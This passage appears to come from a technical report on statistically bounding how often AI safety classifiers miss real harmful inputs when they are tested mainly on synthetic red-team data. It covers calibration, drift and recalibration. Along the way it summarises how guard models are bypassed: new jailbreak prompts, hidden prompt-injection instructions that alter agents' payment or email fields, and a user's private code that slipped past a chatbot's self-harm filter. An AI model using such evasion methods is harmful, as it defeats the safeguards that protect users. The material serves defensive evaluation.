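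In the worst case, errors in the weights can raise the error rate much more. According to a bound by Lei and Candès, which Pournaderi cites, the error rate can exceed its target by up to half the average absolute error in the weights. With two types, this equals the error in the estimated share. That share has a standard error of eight percentage points in the example, so an ordinary sampling error could make the excess as large as a 5% target itself. The excess reaches the bound only if the classifier misses every input of one type and none of the other.

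#### Types that the generator never produces

Weighting cannot correct for a type of attack that is absent from the synthetic data. Suppose a tenth of real attacks are in a language the generator never uses, and the other 90% have a miss rate of 3%. The weight for the missing type would be 0.1/0, which is undefined, and there are no synthetic examples from which to estimate its miss rate m_3. The real miss rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × m_3, which could be anything from 2.7% to 12.7%. Tibshirani and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that any input that can occur in the target population can also occur in the calibration population. Zou and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call overlap, when they adapt prediction-powered inference to a change in the inputs.

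The real positives give only a weak check on overlap. Even if all 40 belong to types the generator covers, up to 7.2% of real attacks could be of other types, at 95% confidence, and the classifier might miss all of the attacks of those other types.

Real and synthetic attacks may also differ within a type. If the classifier misses 9.5% of real disguised requests instead of 5.5%, the true miss rate is 5.0%, but the weighted estimate is still 3.0%. The real sample would rarely reveal this difference. Even if both real misses were among the 20 disguised requests, a sample of that size contains two or more misses about 30% of the time when the miss rate is 5.5%. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) drops the assumption that outcomes match exactly and weakens its guarantee to account for the deviation, but a developer would still need to know how large the deviation could be.

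A cruder bound doesn't require estimating the weights. If no kind of input is more than B times as common among real attacks as among synthetic ones, the real miss rate is at most B times the synthetic one. Pournaderi describes a calibration method by Park and colleagues that uses this inequality. If B is 5, the 1.3% bound on the synthetic miss rate gives a 6.5% bound on the real one.

### Borrowing the gap from earlier harm categories

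A developer who adds a new harm category may have no real positives in it. Tan and Zrnic's method can still use the 40 incidents in the running example by assuming that the gap in the new category resembles the gaps the developer has already measured in other categories. The assumption that red-teamed inputs are harder can also give a bound with no real data from the new category, but Tan and Zrnic's method bases the size of the gap on measurements.

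The formal condition is task exchangeability. A task, in this setting, is a harm category together with its population of real attacks. Tasks are exchangeable if the probability of seeing a given set of tasks and their data does not depend on their order, so the new category is equally likely to have the smallest gap, the largest or any rank in between. The method has four steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval for the synthetic miss rate in the new category, with error level α₁.
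2. For each of T past categories, use real and synthetic positives to compute a confidence interval for the gap, with error level α₂.
3. Sort the upper ends of these T intervals and take the one at rank (T + 1)(1 − α₃/2), rounded up. Take a low-ranked lower end in the same way.
4. Add these two values to the ends of the interval from step 1.

The resulting interval contains the real miss rate in the new category with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂ + α₃). The reasoning is the same as for conformal calibration, except that past categories replace calibration positives.

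It also needs a similar number of them. If there are too few past categories, the rank in step 3 is T + 1 and the interval has no finite end. Tan and Zrnic note that α₃ must be at least 2/(T + 1). A developer who needs only an upper bound can put all of α₃ on one side, which halves this to 1/(T + 1). If 70% of the permitted error goes to α₃, as in their simulations, the method needs this many past categories:

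| Confidence | Two-sided interval | Upper bound only |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 7 |
| 90% | 28 | 14 |
| 95% | 57 | 28 |

Few developers are likely to have measured the gap in 28 categories. The benchmark of difficult production prompts in the GPT-5.6 card has eight categories. With eight, α₃ would have to be at least 1/9, so the confidence would be below 89% even if the other two error levels were negligible.

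Each past category also needs many real positives. Suppose a developer has 28 categories with 40 real positives each, and the classifier misses none of the 1,120. With α₂ at 1%, the upper bound on the real miss rate in each category is still 10.9%. If the synthetic miss rate is about 1% everywhere, the bound for the new category is about 11%. To lower the bound for each past category to 1%, the developer would need 459 real positives in each, with no misses.

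The condition applies to the data sets as well as the categories, so the sample sizes must be exchangeable too. Tan and Zrnic offer a version for when they are not, which divides α₂ by the number of past categories. In this example, that version would raise the 10.9% to 18%.

#### Tests on surveys and chatbots

Tan and Zrnic did not test the method on harmful inputs. They used three collections of real data:

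- **Political attitudes.** The tasks were 33 average ratings of social and political groups by American voters, with GPT-3.5 simulating the respondents. Gaps from a 2016 survey served to calibrate the 2020 estimates. At a target of 85%, the intervals contained the real average in 97% of tasks, while intervals that treated the simulated answers as real did so in 3%.
- **Presidential approval.** There were 48 tasks, one for each combination of 12 survey dates and four regions, with GPT-4o as the simulator. At a target of 80%, the method covered all 48. When Tan and Zrnic calibrated on the 40 earliest tasks and predicted the last eight, it covered all of those as well.
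- **Chatbot comparisons.** For 73 models on the website Arena, an automatic rater stood in for human voters. At a target of 90%, the intervals contained every model's human win rate, against 19% for intervals based on the automatic ratings alone.

The resulting intervals were wide. The political intervals had a median width of 30 points on a 100-point scale, even though each past task had between 435 and 780 real respondents. In a simulation with 40 past tasks and 1,000 real observations in each, the average interval was 26 points wide, although the gap varied between tasks with a standard deviation of only 2.5 percentage points. The proportions being estimated were spread around 50%, where sampling error is greatest, so intervals for a low miss rate would be narrower. The Arena intervals were about 7 points wide with a median of nearly 8,000 comparisons per model, and even that width would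 be too large to support a claim of a 1% miss rate.

#### When a new category is unlike the old ones

Tan and Zrnic call exchangeability a substantive requirement that researchers should not take for granted. They think it may be natural for repeated surveys or for AI models from the same family. Exchangeability is harder to defend for harm categories. A developer often adds a category because a new capability has created a new kind of misuse, so the new category is unlikely to be a random draw from the same collection as the existing ones. The categories with enough real positives to measure a gap are also the ones where attacks are common and easy to recognise.

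The guarantee is also an average over categories, so a method that works for 19 of 20 categories but fails badly for biological weapons would satisfy it at 95%.

A second version of the method lets the developer give more weight to the past categories that seem most relevant. The guarantee then holds even without exchangeability, but its confidence is reduced by a penalty. This penalty measures how much the probabilities change when the new category swaps places with an old one, and the developer cannot calculate it without real data from the new category.

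Once some real positives arrive, the developer can split the permitted error between a real-only bound and the task-exchangeability bound and report the lower one. For 2 misses in 40, halving the error level raises the real-only bound from 14.9% to 16.9%, so the reported bound is at most two points worse. Tan and Zrnic point out that the possible gain is larger than with GESPI, which can never go below the real-only bound at its looser error level. But the guarantee holds only if the categories are exchangeable.

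### Reporting the bound for a range of gaps

A developer who cannot defend any single value of Δ can report the bound for many values and let readers judge which are believable. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. In the running example:

| Largest gap assumed | 95% upper bound on the real miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.3% |
| 2 points | 3.3% |
| 3.7 points | 5.0% |
| 8.7 points | 10.0% |
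| 13.6 points | 14.9% (the real-only bound) |

The most useful number is the gap at which the safety claim fails. A claim that the real miss rate is at most 5% fails if the gap exceeds 3.7 points. The 40 real positives suggest a gap of about four points, so to defend the claim, the developer would have to argue that the real sample happened to contain unusually many misses. A claim of at most 10% holds for gaps up to 8.7 points, well above the estimate, though the real data do not rule out a gap that large.

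Generating more synthetic positives hardly changes these limits. With 40,000 of them and the same miss rate, the 5% claim holds for a gap of up to 3.9 points instead of 3.7.

The developer can also express the assumption as a ratio. The 5% claim fails if the real miss rate could be more than about 3.8 times the synthetic one. OpenAI reports an error in this form in the GPT-5.6 card, where it compares the rates of prohibited output in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.5 with those in actual use and finds a median error of 1.2 times. But that simulation generated new replies to real users' conversations, so its result would not justify assuming a ratio of 1.2 for synthetic attacks.

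A gap of 3.7 points is easier to judge with a possible cause in mind, such as a kind of attack that the generator never writes and the classifier always misses. If such attacks made up 3.7% of real harmful inputs, about one in 27, the 5% claim would fail. To rule out a share that large with 95% confidence, the developer would need 80 verified real positives, all of kinds that the generator covers. But if the classifier missed none of just 59 real positives, the developer could make the 5% claim without any synthetic data.

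## Are synthetic and real harmful inputs missed at similar rates, and does the difference last?

In the running example, a gap of more than 3.7 percentage points between the real and synthetic miss rates would invalidate a claim that the classifier misses at most 5% of real attacks. Differences measured for other classifiers give some idea of whether a gap that large is likely. A good study would run one classifier at one threshold on confirmed harmful inputs from real users and on synthetic ones that break the same policy, then count the misses in each set. The available studies only approximate this. They often report accuracy or agreement instead of misses, and their "human" inputs sometimes come from researchers. But they find differences of tens of percentage points, in both directions.

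### Human-written and generated queries

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*. They ran three guard models, which are classifiers that label a text safe or unsafe, on queries about self-harm and on requests for medical advice. For each topic they had three kinds of query:

- **Human-written.** These came from published collections. For self-harm, the cited source is a 2021 paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so the writers were probably actual people, but they were addressing other forum members and not a chatbot. The medical queries came from two research data sets.
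- **Generic synthetic.** A language model wrote these from a short prompt. For self-harm, the prompt gave it a definition of the policy and told it to act as a red-teamer.
- **Structured synthetic.** The NodeSyn method divides a policy into three levels of topics, searches for published documents on each topic and notes which groups of people they concern. A language model then writes queries from the point of view of those groups.

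The table gives the bypass rate, the share of queries that the guard model labelled safe.

| Topic and guard model | Human-written | Generic synthetic | Structured synthetic | Human-written minus generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, model A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% | −6.0 points |
| Self-harm, model B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% | +2.4 points |
| Self-harm, model C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% | +38.3 points |
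| Medical advice, model A | 67.1% | 1.7% | 78.8% | +65.4 points |
| Medical advice, model B | 60.3% | 68.4% | 81.4% | −8.1 points |
| Medical advice, model C | 32.2% | 29.2% | 50.2% | +3.0 points |

A developer who tested model C on the generic self-harm queries would have seen a bypass rate of 2%, when the rate on human-written ones was 40%. For model A, the rate on human-written queries was 6 points lower than on generic ones for self-harm but 65 points higher for medical advice, so assuming the same difference in both categories would have caused a large error.

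The structured queries bypassed every guard model more often than the human-written ones did, by 7 to 43 points. This is weak evidence that a hard enough synthetic test gives a conservative estimate, because a bypass is a miss only if the query is harmful, and human reviewers checked only that the queries were relevant to the topic. Some structured queries take the viewpoint of researchers or healthcare professionals, who may have good reasons to ask about self-harm, so a guard model may be right to label them safe. The medical results are even weaker evidence, because the guard models have no specific category for medical advice.

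Rashid and colleagues also report violation rates for self-harm, which are easy to confuse with miss rates. A violation rate is the share of pairs, each a query and a chatbot's answer, that a guard model labels unsafe. For the structured queries it was between 0.6% and 4.2%. Most of the chatbots' answers were safe, so these low rates don't mean that the guard models missed more than 95% of harmful content. They may well have missed some, because an automatic rater judged between 10% and 25% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The rater was itself wrong in about 9% of the ratings that people checked.

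### Inputs from actual users

In *CG-Probes*, by Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026), two oncologists graded 90 real queries, which patients had entered in the search function of a Czech cancer centre's website, and 110 synthetic ones. They graded each query for medical urgency, psychological distress and the sensitivity of the topic. The paper measured how well several classifiers agreed with the doctors using a weighted kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Language-model classifiers scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the synthetic queries but mostly between 0.64 and 0.89 on the real ones. A probe, a much simpler classifier that computes a single number from the list of numbers a model uses to represent the query, did about equally well on both, scoring 0.63 on synthetic and 0.65 on real queries for medical urgency.

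The way the researchers built the test may explain part of this contrast. They kept a synthetic query only if a language model confirmed its grade, which removed queries that language models find ambiguous and left ones that were easy for other language models. They also used synthetic queries mainly to fill the most urgent grades, and agreement is easier on clear extremes. A developer who keeps only the synthetic positives that a model confirms will probably underestimate the miss rate of any classifier that resembles that model.

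On 28 real queries that a separate language model had labelled as medical emergencies, OpenAI's open guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 8 (29%) and the probe missed none. But the probe also flagged 19.5% of harmless real queries while the guard model flagged none, so their thresholds were not comparable. Of the nine emergencies that the oncologists graded themselves, the guard model missed one and the probe missed none. Řeháček and colleagues do not give a matching count of misses on synthetic emergencies, so the difference between synthetic and real miss rates is unknown.

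The same problem affects *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a study from the bank JPMorgan Chase. The study trained small classifiers on real harmless queries and synthetic unsafe ones, then tested them only on real queries that people had labelled. The test set for detecting prompt injection, meaning attempts to override an application's instructions, had 114 unsafe and 467 safe queries. The test set for detecting off-topic questions had 46 unsafe and 154 safe queries. The paper reports accuracy and macro F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall, and macro F1 is its average over the safe and unsafe classes.

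In the first test, the prompt-injection classifier had an accuracy of 95% and a macro F1 of 0.92. From these figures, we can work out only that it missed between 0 and 28 of the 114 attacks, or 0% to 25%. In the off-topic test, an accuracy of 76% and a macro F1 of 0.66 are possible only if the classifier missed about half of the 46 unsafe queries. Without a score on synthetic test queries, we can't tell whether a synthetic test would have predicted that miss rate.

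Lakara and colleagues tried to make the synthetic queries realistic. They had a second language model guess which of two queries was real, and rewrote the generator's prompt in response. All the real queries in these comparisons were harmless, so the generator could learn how ordinary customers write but received no examples from real attackers.

#### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited 20,000 logged conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Several of them work for the company that makes Ash. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that this model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not. They confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash still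 offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

These counts let us estimate a lower limit for the classifier's miss rate. Of the conversations the judge flagged, the classifier had detected 456. If all of those detections were correct, it missed 80 of 536 positives, or 15%. Any false alarms among them would make the true number of positives smaller and the miss rate higher. The simulated tests in the same paper examined chatbots' replies, so they don't provide a synthetic miss rate for the classifier.

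Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. This gives the paper's most reassuring figure, an upper bound of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which someone at risk gets no help. As a share of only the conversations with someone at risk, the 95% upper bound is 39%, because the sample contained just six of them.

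### Public prompts and new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new prompts. The public set combined benchmark requests by researchers, jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023, and harmless conversations. The new prompts were the author's own. (An older benchmark, ToxicChat, had drawn on real conversations between users and AI systems, but it was not part of this test.)

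Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%. On the new ones its accuracy was 33.8%, a drop of 57.2 points. The two sets had very different shares of harmless prompts, so this is not a difference in miss rates. However, the published totals imply that the model failed to flag about 10% of the public harmful prompts and between 64% and 71% of the new ones, which is a drop of similar size. (The listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445, so these figures are approximate.)

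Young suggests that the guard models may have been trained on the public prompts or adapted too closely to their style, but acknowledges that the new prompts may be harder. The new prompts may also be biased toward attacks that Young expected to succeed. The result gives developers reason to be wary of reusing old test prompts, but it doesn't show how often real attackers get past the guard models.

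The smallest drops were 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and 9.9 points for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B. Young recommends considering these two models where developers expect new attacks. But they were also the worst of the ten on harmless prompts, failing to mark about a third of them as safe. Since 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, a model that flags many inputs indiscriminately will do relatively well on that set. A fair comparison would set each model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate.

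### The sign of the gap

If red-team results are to count as a conservative estimate, the classifier must miss red-teamed inputs at least as often as real ones. Young's results, averaged over all ten guard models, show how much this depends on the test set:

| Prompts | Who wrote them | Share wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, by category | Researchers | 8% to 24% |
| Jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023 | People trying to get past chatbots' safeguards | 46% |
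| New prompts, five main categories | The study's author | 74% to 88% |

If we take the collected jailbreaks as the real population, a developer who tested on JailbreakBench would have underestimated the miss rate by 22 to 38 points, and one who tested on the new prompts would have overestimated it by 28 to 42 points. Both sets came from researchers, so knowing who wrote the test inputs is not enough to predict whether the estimate will be too high or too low. The collected jailbreaks are also imperfect evidence about current attackers, because they have been public for years and guard model developers may have trained on them.

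*NodeSyn* also shows that the sign of the gap can change even when the generator stays the same. Its generic self-harm queries were slightly too hard for one guard model and far too easy for another. Similarly, generated photographs worked for magpies but not for huskies. A developer who wants to assume the gap is zero therefore needs evidence for the particular classifier, harm category and test set.

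### Why a bound goes out of date

Suppose a developer has a reliable bound on the real miss rate, because the classifier missed none of 59 real positives confirmed last quarter. The upper bound is 5%. This quarter, a tenth of harmful inputs use a new technique that the classifier always misses, and nothing else has changed. The miss rate could now be as high as

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%.

The old bound is still correct for inputs like last quarter's, but these now make up only nine tenths of the total. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this calculation. If a threshold keeps the average error at or below α in the old population, the average error in the new population is at most α plus the total variation distance between the two. That distance is at most 10 points in the example, but in practice the developer doesn't know it, so the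 formula shows how a bound can fail but doesn't provide a new one.

The change can also come from users who are not attackers. One user told Ash, a chatbot, that certain shapes, symbols and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in this code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages. A generator is unlikely to produce such a private code, and last month's positives would not contain it either.

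A fixed synthetic test cannot detect this kind of drift. If the classifier, the threshold and the 4,000 synthetic positives stay the same, the synthetic miss rate stays at 1% every quarter, whatever attackers do. Any change in the real miss rate therefore changes the gap by the same amount. Training the classifier on more examples from the same generator can also widen the gap, since it may lower the synthetic miss rate without changing the real one.

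None of the studies above measures the gap for the same classifier at two dates. Stamatis and colleagues sampled conversations from September and December 2025, but the judge needed one vote in four to flag a conversation in September and three in four in December. The two months' counts of missed conversations are therefore not comparable.

### Frozen thresholds

Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when a developer keeps an old threshold under new conditions. They studied AI agents that send emails, make payments and take other actions by filling in fields such as "recipient" or "amount". Hidden instructions in a web page or an email can change a field against the user's wishes. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text has influenced each field, and the system blocks fields that score above the threshold. Among the fields that determine where an action goes, the target was for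 at most 2% to be manipulated fields that the system failed to block. The attacks came from two research benchmarks, not from real incidents.

The main test covered eight new combinations of attacks and language models, with 20 random divisions of the data:

| Conformal thresholds | Recalibrated on new data? | Tests within the 2% limit | Average worst error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all fields | No | 57.5% | 5.2% |
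| One for each type of field | No | 100% | 0.0% |
| One for each type of field | Yes | 97.5% | 0.8% |

The separate thresholds still worked without recalibration, and they also stayed within the limit in all 24 tests with unfamiliar sets of tools. Recalibrating them made the results slightly worse, probably because the old thresholds were stricter than necessary and the new ones used some of the permitted 2%. A frozen threshold can therefore keep working when conditions change if it started with enough margin. But Rahman and colleagues treat these successes only as observations, because the conformal guarantee no longer applies once the population changes.

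Bista and colleagues found that the effect of a shift on their email filters' false alarms depended on the classifier as well as the data, as it did for the gap. They calibrated each filter to a 1% false-alarm rate on legitimate emails from one collection, tested it on legitimate emails from another, and then swapped the collections. In one direction, the BERT filter's false-alarm rate reached 2.1%, while GPT-4o's was zero. In the other, GPT-4o's reached 1.7%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% in both directions.

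### What recalibration restores

To recalibrate, the developer collects new real positives, scores them with the current classifier and chooses the threshold again. If the new positives represent current harmful inputs, the guarantee is valid again for such inputs. In one experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the detector's scores became steadily noisier over nine stages. The error rate rose from 1.7% to 5.7% with a frozen threshold from a simpler method, but stayed between 0.1% and 0.5% with repeated conformal recalibration.

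Recalibration moves the threshold but does not make the classifier better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones, so a developer whose classifier can no longer separate them needs a better classifier more than a new threshold. In another experiment, attackers stopped leaving the exact text of the manipulated value where the detector could find it. The probability that the detector would rank a manipulated field above a harmless one fell from 76% to 39%, which is worse than guessing. A threshold set before the change let through 4.8% of manipulated fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Conformal recalibration brought this down to 0.04%, but only by blocking or altering 84% of harmless fields. The old threshold again came from a simpler method, so recalibration may not account for the whole improvement. A detector that compared short sequences of characters reduced the share of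 harmless fields blocked or altered to 64%, but it was tested against attackers who disguised the value instead of removing it.

Recalibration also needs data. Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 calibration fields of the most important type for each language model. A developer who confirms 20 real positives a quarter needs three quarters to collect the 59 required for an upper bound of 5% if none are missed, and by then the oldest are about nine months old. Using only the latest quarter's 20 positives keeps the sample current, but the upper bound is then 13.9% even if none are missed. Combining several quarters lowers the upper bound but assumes that attacks have not changed in the meantime.

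Even with enough data, the developer can only update the threshold after the inputs have changed. If a new technique appears in the first week of a quarter and the developer recalibrates at the end, the old threshold stays in use for almost three months. Each recalibration also risks an unlucky sample. If each quarter's bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of four independent bounds is too low can reach 18.5%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the developer could allow 1.25% per quarter, but would then need 86 real positives without a miss each time instead of 59.

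A new classifier needs a new calibration even if attackers have not changed. Small changes in settings can matter too. When Řeháček and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the OpenAI guard model from low to medium, it missed 12 of the 28 emergencies instead of 8. Bista and colleagues recommend that after any change to a model or its prompt, the developer freeze the new version, collect fresh calibration data and score it before deployment.

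For a safety classifier, the developer can rescore old positives with little effort because experts have already confirmed that they are harmful. This works if attacks have stayed the same and the developer kept the old positives out of the new classifier's training data. Keeping them out means training without the recorded misses, which are the most useful examples for improving the classifier. If the developer trains on all 59 confirmed attacks, none of them can count toward the new bound, and replacing them at 20 a quarter will take another nine months.

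## How much variance is saved with few real examples?

A developer who can confirm only 20 real positives a quarter would benefit from any method that gets more information out of each one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can do this if its two samples come from the same population and its predictions are correlated with the true outcomes. The benefit depends on how strong that correlation is.

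The first condition could hold if a service keeps a rewritten version of every confirmed attack, several thousand in all, but for privacy reasons deletes all the original texts except 40 chosen at random. If the developer later builds a new classifier, it can run on all the rewritten texts but on only 40 originals. Each rewritten text corresponds to one real attack, so the 40 surviving pairs show how closely the classifier's outcomes on the two versions agree.

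### The best possible saving

Let Y be 1 if the classifier misses an original and 0 if it catches it, and let f be the same for the counterpart. The PPI estimate is the average of Y over the 40 originals, plus λ times the difference between the average of f over all counterparts and its average over the 40. With thousands of counterparts, the average over all of them is almost exact, so the variance of the estimate is

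[σ² − 2λ × Cov(Y, f) + λ² × σ_f²] / n,

where σ² is the variance of Y, σ_f² is the variance of f and n is the number of originals. The middle term is the benefit of the correction and the last is the noise it adds. The variance is lowest at λ = Cov(Y, f)/σ_f², where it equals

σ²(1 − ρ²)/n.

Here ρ is the correlation between Y and f. The originals alone give a variance of σ²/n, so the best possible saving is ρ².

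| Correlation ρ | Variance saved | Interval narrower by | 40 real positives are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 40 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 53 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | 78 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | 211 |

The variance saved depends on the square of ρ, so a weak correlation saves almost none. If the true miss rate is 5% and ρ is 0.5, the standard error falls from 3.45 to 2.98 percentage points. Halving the width of the interval would require a correlation of 0.87. Guarded borrowing can reduce variability much more when the synthetic data match the real data, but it introduces some bias.

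Generating more counterparts hardly helps. With N counterparts, the saving is ρ² × N/(n + N), so 400 provide 91% of the possible saving and 4,000 provide 99%.

These savings require the best λ. If Y and f have equal variances, the original method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, which fixes λ at 1, reduces the variance only when the correlation ρ exceeds 0.5. At ρ = 0.3, it raises the variance by 40%.

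### Estimating the weight from the same few examples

PPI++ prevents such losses in large samples by estimating λ from the data, but this estimate is unreliable when there are few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact loss from estimating λ when the collection of predictions is very large.

They start with outcomes and predictions that follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If the developer estimates λ from all n labelled examples and then uses the same examples for the final estimate, the variance is

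(σ²/n) × [1 + 1/(n − 1) − ρ² × (n − 2)/(n − 1)].

This is lower than σ²/n only if |ρ| is greater than 1/√(n − 2). With useless predictions, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 1/(n − 1), because the estimated weight is never exactly zero, so the correction adds noise.

A second version, called cross-fitting, splits the labelled examples in half. It estimates λ on one half and applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Each weight comes from n/2 examples, so ρ must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2) for cross-fitting to reduce variance.

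| Real positives | Correlation needed, same examples | Correlation needed, cross-fitted | Saving at ρ = 0.5, same examples | Saving at ρ = 0.5, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 18% | 11% |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 22% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 24% | 22% |

These thresholds assume Gaussian data, but a miss is a yes-or-no outcome. Mani and colleagues also derive the exact variance of the cross-fitted estimate for any distribution. It equals the real-only variance, minus the gain from the correlation, plus a loss from errors in estimating the covariance, plus a term for the dependence between the two halves. The last two terms shrink in proportion to 1/n², so the large-sample theory ignores them.

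For yes-or-no labels, they compared the methods' variance at different levels of prediction accuracy. With 20 labels, no single method had the lowest variance across the range of accuracy they considered plausible in their example. With 50 labels, cross-fitted PPI++ had the lowest variance throughout that range. They then drew repeated small samples from two real data sets. On protein data with predictions from AlphaFold, the correlation was 0.81, but the cross-fitted estimate still needed about 20 labels to beat the estimate from labelled data alone, and the version without splitting needed about 10. The Gaussian formulas give 8 and 4 labels for these thresholds. On a data set of galaxies, the cross-fitted estimate needed 12 labels and the version without splitting needed 6.

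Rare misses make the problem much worse. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of the originals and 5% of the counterparts, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. With 40 real positives, the exact formula gives the cross-fitted estimate a variance 43% higher than that of an estimate from the real positives alone, although 40 is more than enough according to the Gaussian rule. The two variances do not become equal until there are about 110 real positives.

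This happens because each half contains only 20 pairs, and the classifier misses both texts in just 2.6% of pairs. In 59% of samples of 20 pairs, it never misses both, and the estimated weight is close to zero or slightly negative. A single pair in which it misses both pushes the weight to about 1. The ideal weight is 0.5, so the developer nearly always uses a weight that is far too low or far too high.

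#### Intervals that are too narrow

The unsplit version tended to have the smaller error in the experiments by Mani and colleagues, but it is biased, and for rare misses the bias makes the classifier look better than it is. With the same rates and correlation, the formula for the bias gives −1.1 percentage points at 40 real positives, so a true miss rate of 5% would come out at 3.9% on average. The bias arises because a sample with many missed counterparts usually produces a high estimated weight, so the correction pulls the estimate down, while a sample with none produces a weight of zero and therefore no upward correction.

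The unsplit version also gives misleading intervals. The usual calculation treats the estimated λ as known in advance. Mani and colleagues show that, with very many predictions, this calculation never gives a higher variance than the real data alone, because it subtracts a squared quantity. The interval is therefore narrower even when the true error is larger. On the protein data with 20 labels, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than either the cross-fitted intervals or those from labelled data alone. When the researchers lowered the correlation to 0.48 by adding noise to the predictions, the cross-fitted intervals widened enough to match the real-only ones, but the unsplit ones still fell short.

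A developer can avoid these problems by fixing λ in advance, for example at a value taken from tests of an earlier classifier. Any fixed λ between zero and twice the ideal value reduces the variance. If the ideal is 0.5 and the developer chooses 0.25, the variance falls by 19% instead of 25%. A developer who reuses an earlier value has to trust that the new classifier treats originals and counterparts much as the old one did. Mani and colleagues similarly conclude that expecting an improvement from the method always requires some assumption about the quality of the predictions.

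### A ceiling when misses are rare

Even with a perfectly chosen weight, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes has an upper limit when one is more common than the other. Let p be the miss rate on originals and q the higher miss rate on counterparts. The classifier cannot miss both texts of a pair more often than it misses the original, so the covariance is at most p − pq. Dividing by the two standard deviations and squaring gives

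ρ² ≤ [p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)].

The largest possible saving is therefore the ratio of the smaller odds to the larger. (If the counterparts have the lower miss rate, p and q swap.) For miss rates of 2% and 20%, the odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 4, so ρ is at most 0.29 and the saving is at most 8%.

| Miss rate on originals | Miss rate on counterparts | Highest possible ρ | Most variance saved |
|---|---|---|---|
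| 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.44 | 19% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.46 | 21% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.62 | 39% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.29 | 8% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.14 | 2% |

The estimate reaches these limits only if every missed original has a missed counterpart (or, if misses are rarer among counterparts, every missed counterpart has a missed original). If the classifier misses 2% of originals and 20% of counterparts, but only half of the missed originals have a missed counterpart, the correlation falls to 0.11 and the variance saving to about 1%.

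When a developer tests a claim about the miss rate with guarded borrowing, making the synthetic inputs somewhat harder than real ones protects against a false claim. But in a paired correction, harder inputs lower the correlation and remove most of the benefit. A developer who wants both benefits needs two sets of synthetic inputs.

A similar limit applies when experts label a random part of real traffic and a second model, the grader, predicts which inputs are harmful. Most of the uncertainty comes from harmful inputs that the classifier did not flag. When these are rare, ρ² is roughly the share of them that the grader finds, multiplied by the share of its "harmful" predictions that are correct. A grader that finds 80% of the unflagged harmful inputs, but whose "harmful" predictions are correct only 20% of the time, would reduce the variance by about 16%.

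#### Using scores as predictions

The ceiling arises because a yes-or-no prediction treats all missed counterparts alike. A score can show that some are much stronger signs of trouble than others. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of counterparts and 2% of originals overall, in this pattern:

| Score of the counterpart | Share of attacks | Miss rate on their originals |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | 2% | 50% |
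| Just below the threshold | 18% | 5% |
| At or above the threshold | 80% | 0.125% |

If the developer records only whether the classifier missed the counterpart, the correlation is 0.27 and the best saving is 7%. If the developer instead uses the miss rate in the right-hand column as the prediction, with the same classifier and texts, the correlation rises to 0.51 and the best saving to 26%.

The developer has to know these miss rates, at least roughly, before using the 40 pairs. At a true miss rate of 2%, the 40 originals will contain about one miss, which is too few to estimate three rates. An earlier classifier's results might provide the rates instead. The method also needs scores that vary, because a guard that scores nearly every input at zero or one gives no more information than the yes-or-no outcome.

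Another way to get a graded prediction is to write several counterparts for each real attack and record the share that the classifier misses, which averages out chance differences in wording. Attacks with and without a surviving original need the same number of counterparts, because otherwise the two averages in the correction might not measure the same thing.

### Paired tests of robots

The fullest test of a paired design comes from robotics, where real trials are much slower than simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a robot arm's control program handles unfamiliar objects. Its method, SureSim, recreates each real set-up in a simulator and uses the differences between the real and simulated results to correct the average over many further simulations. It computes confidence intervals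 with the betting method, which is valid for small samples.

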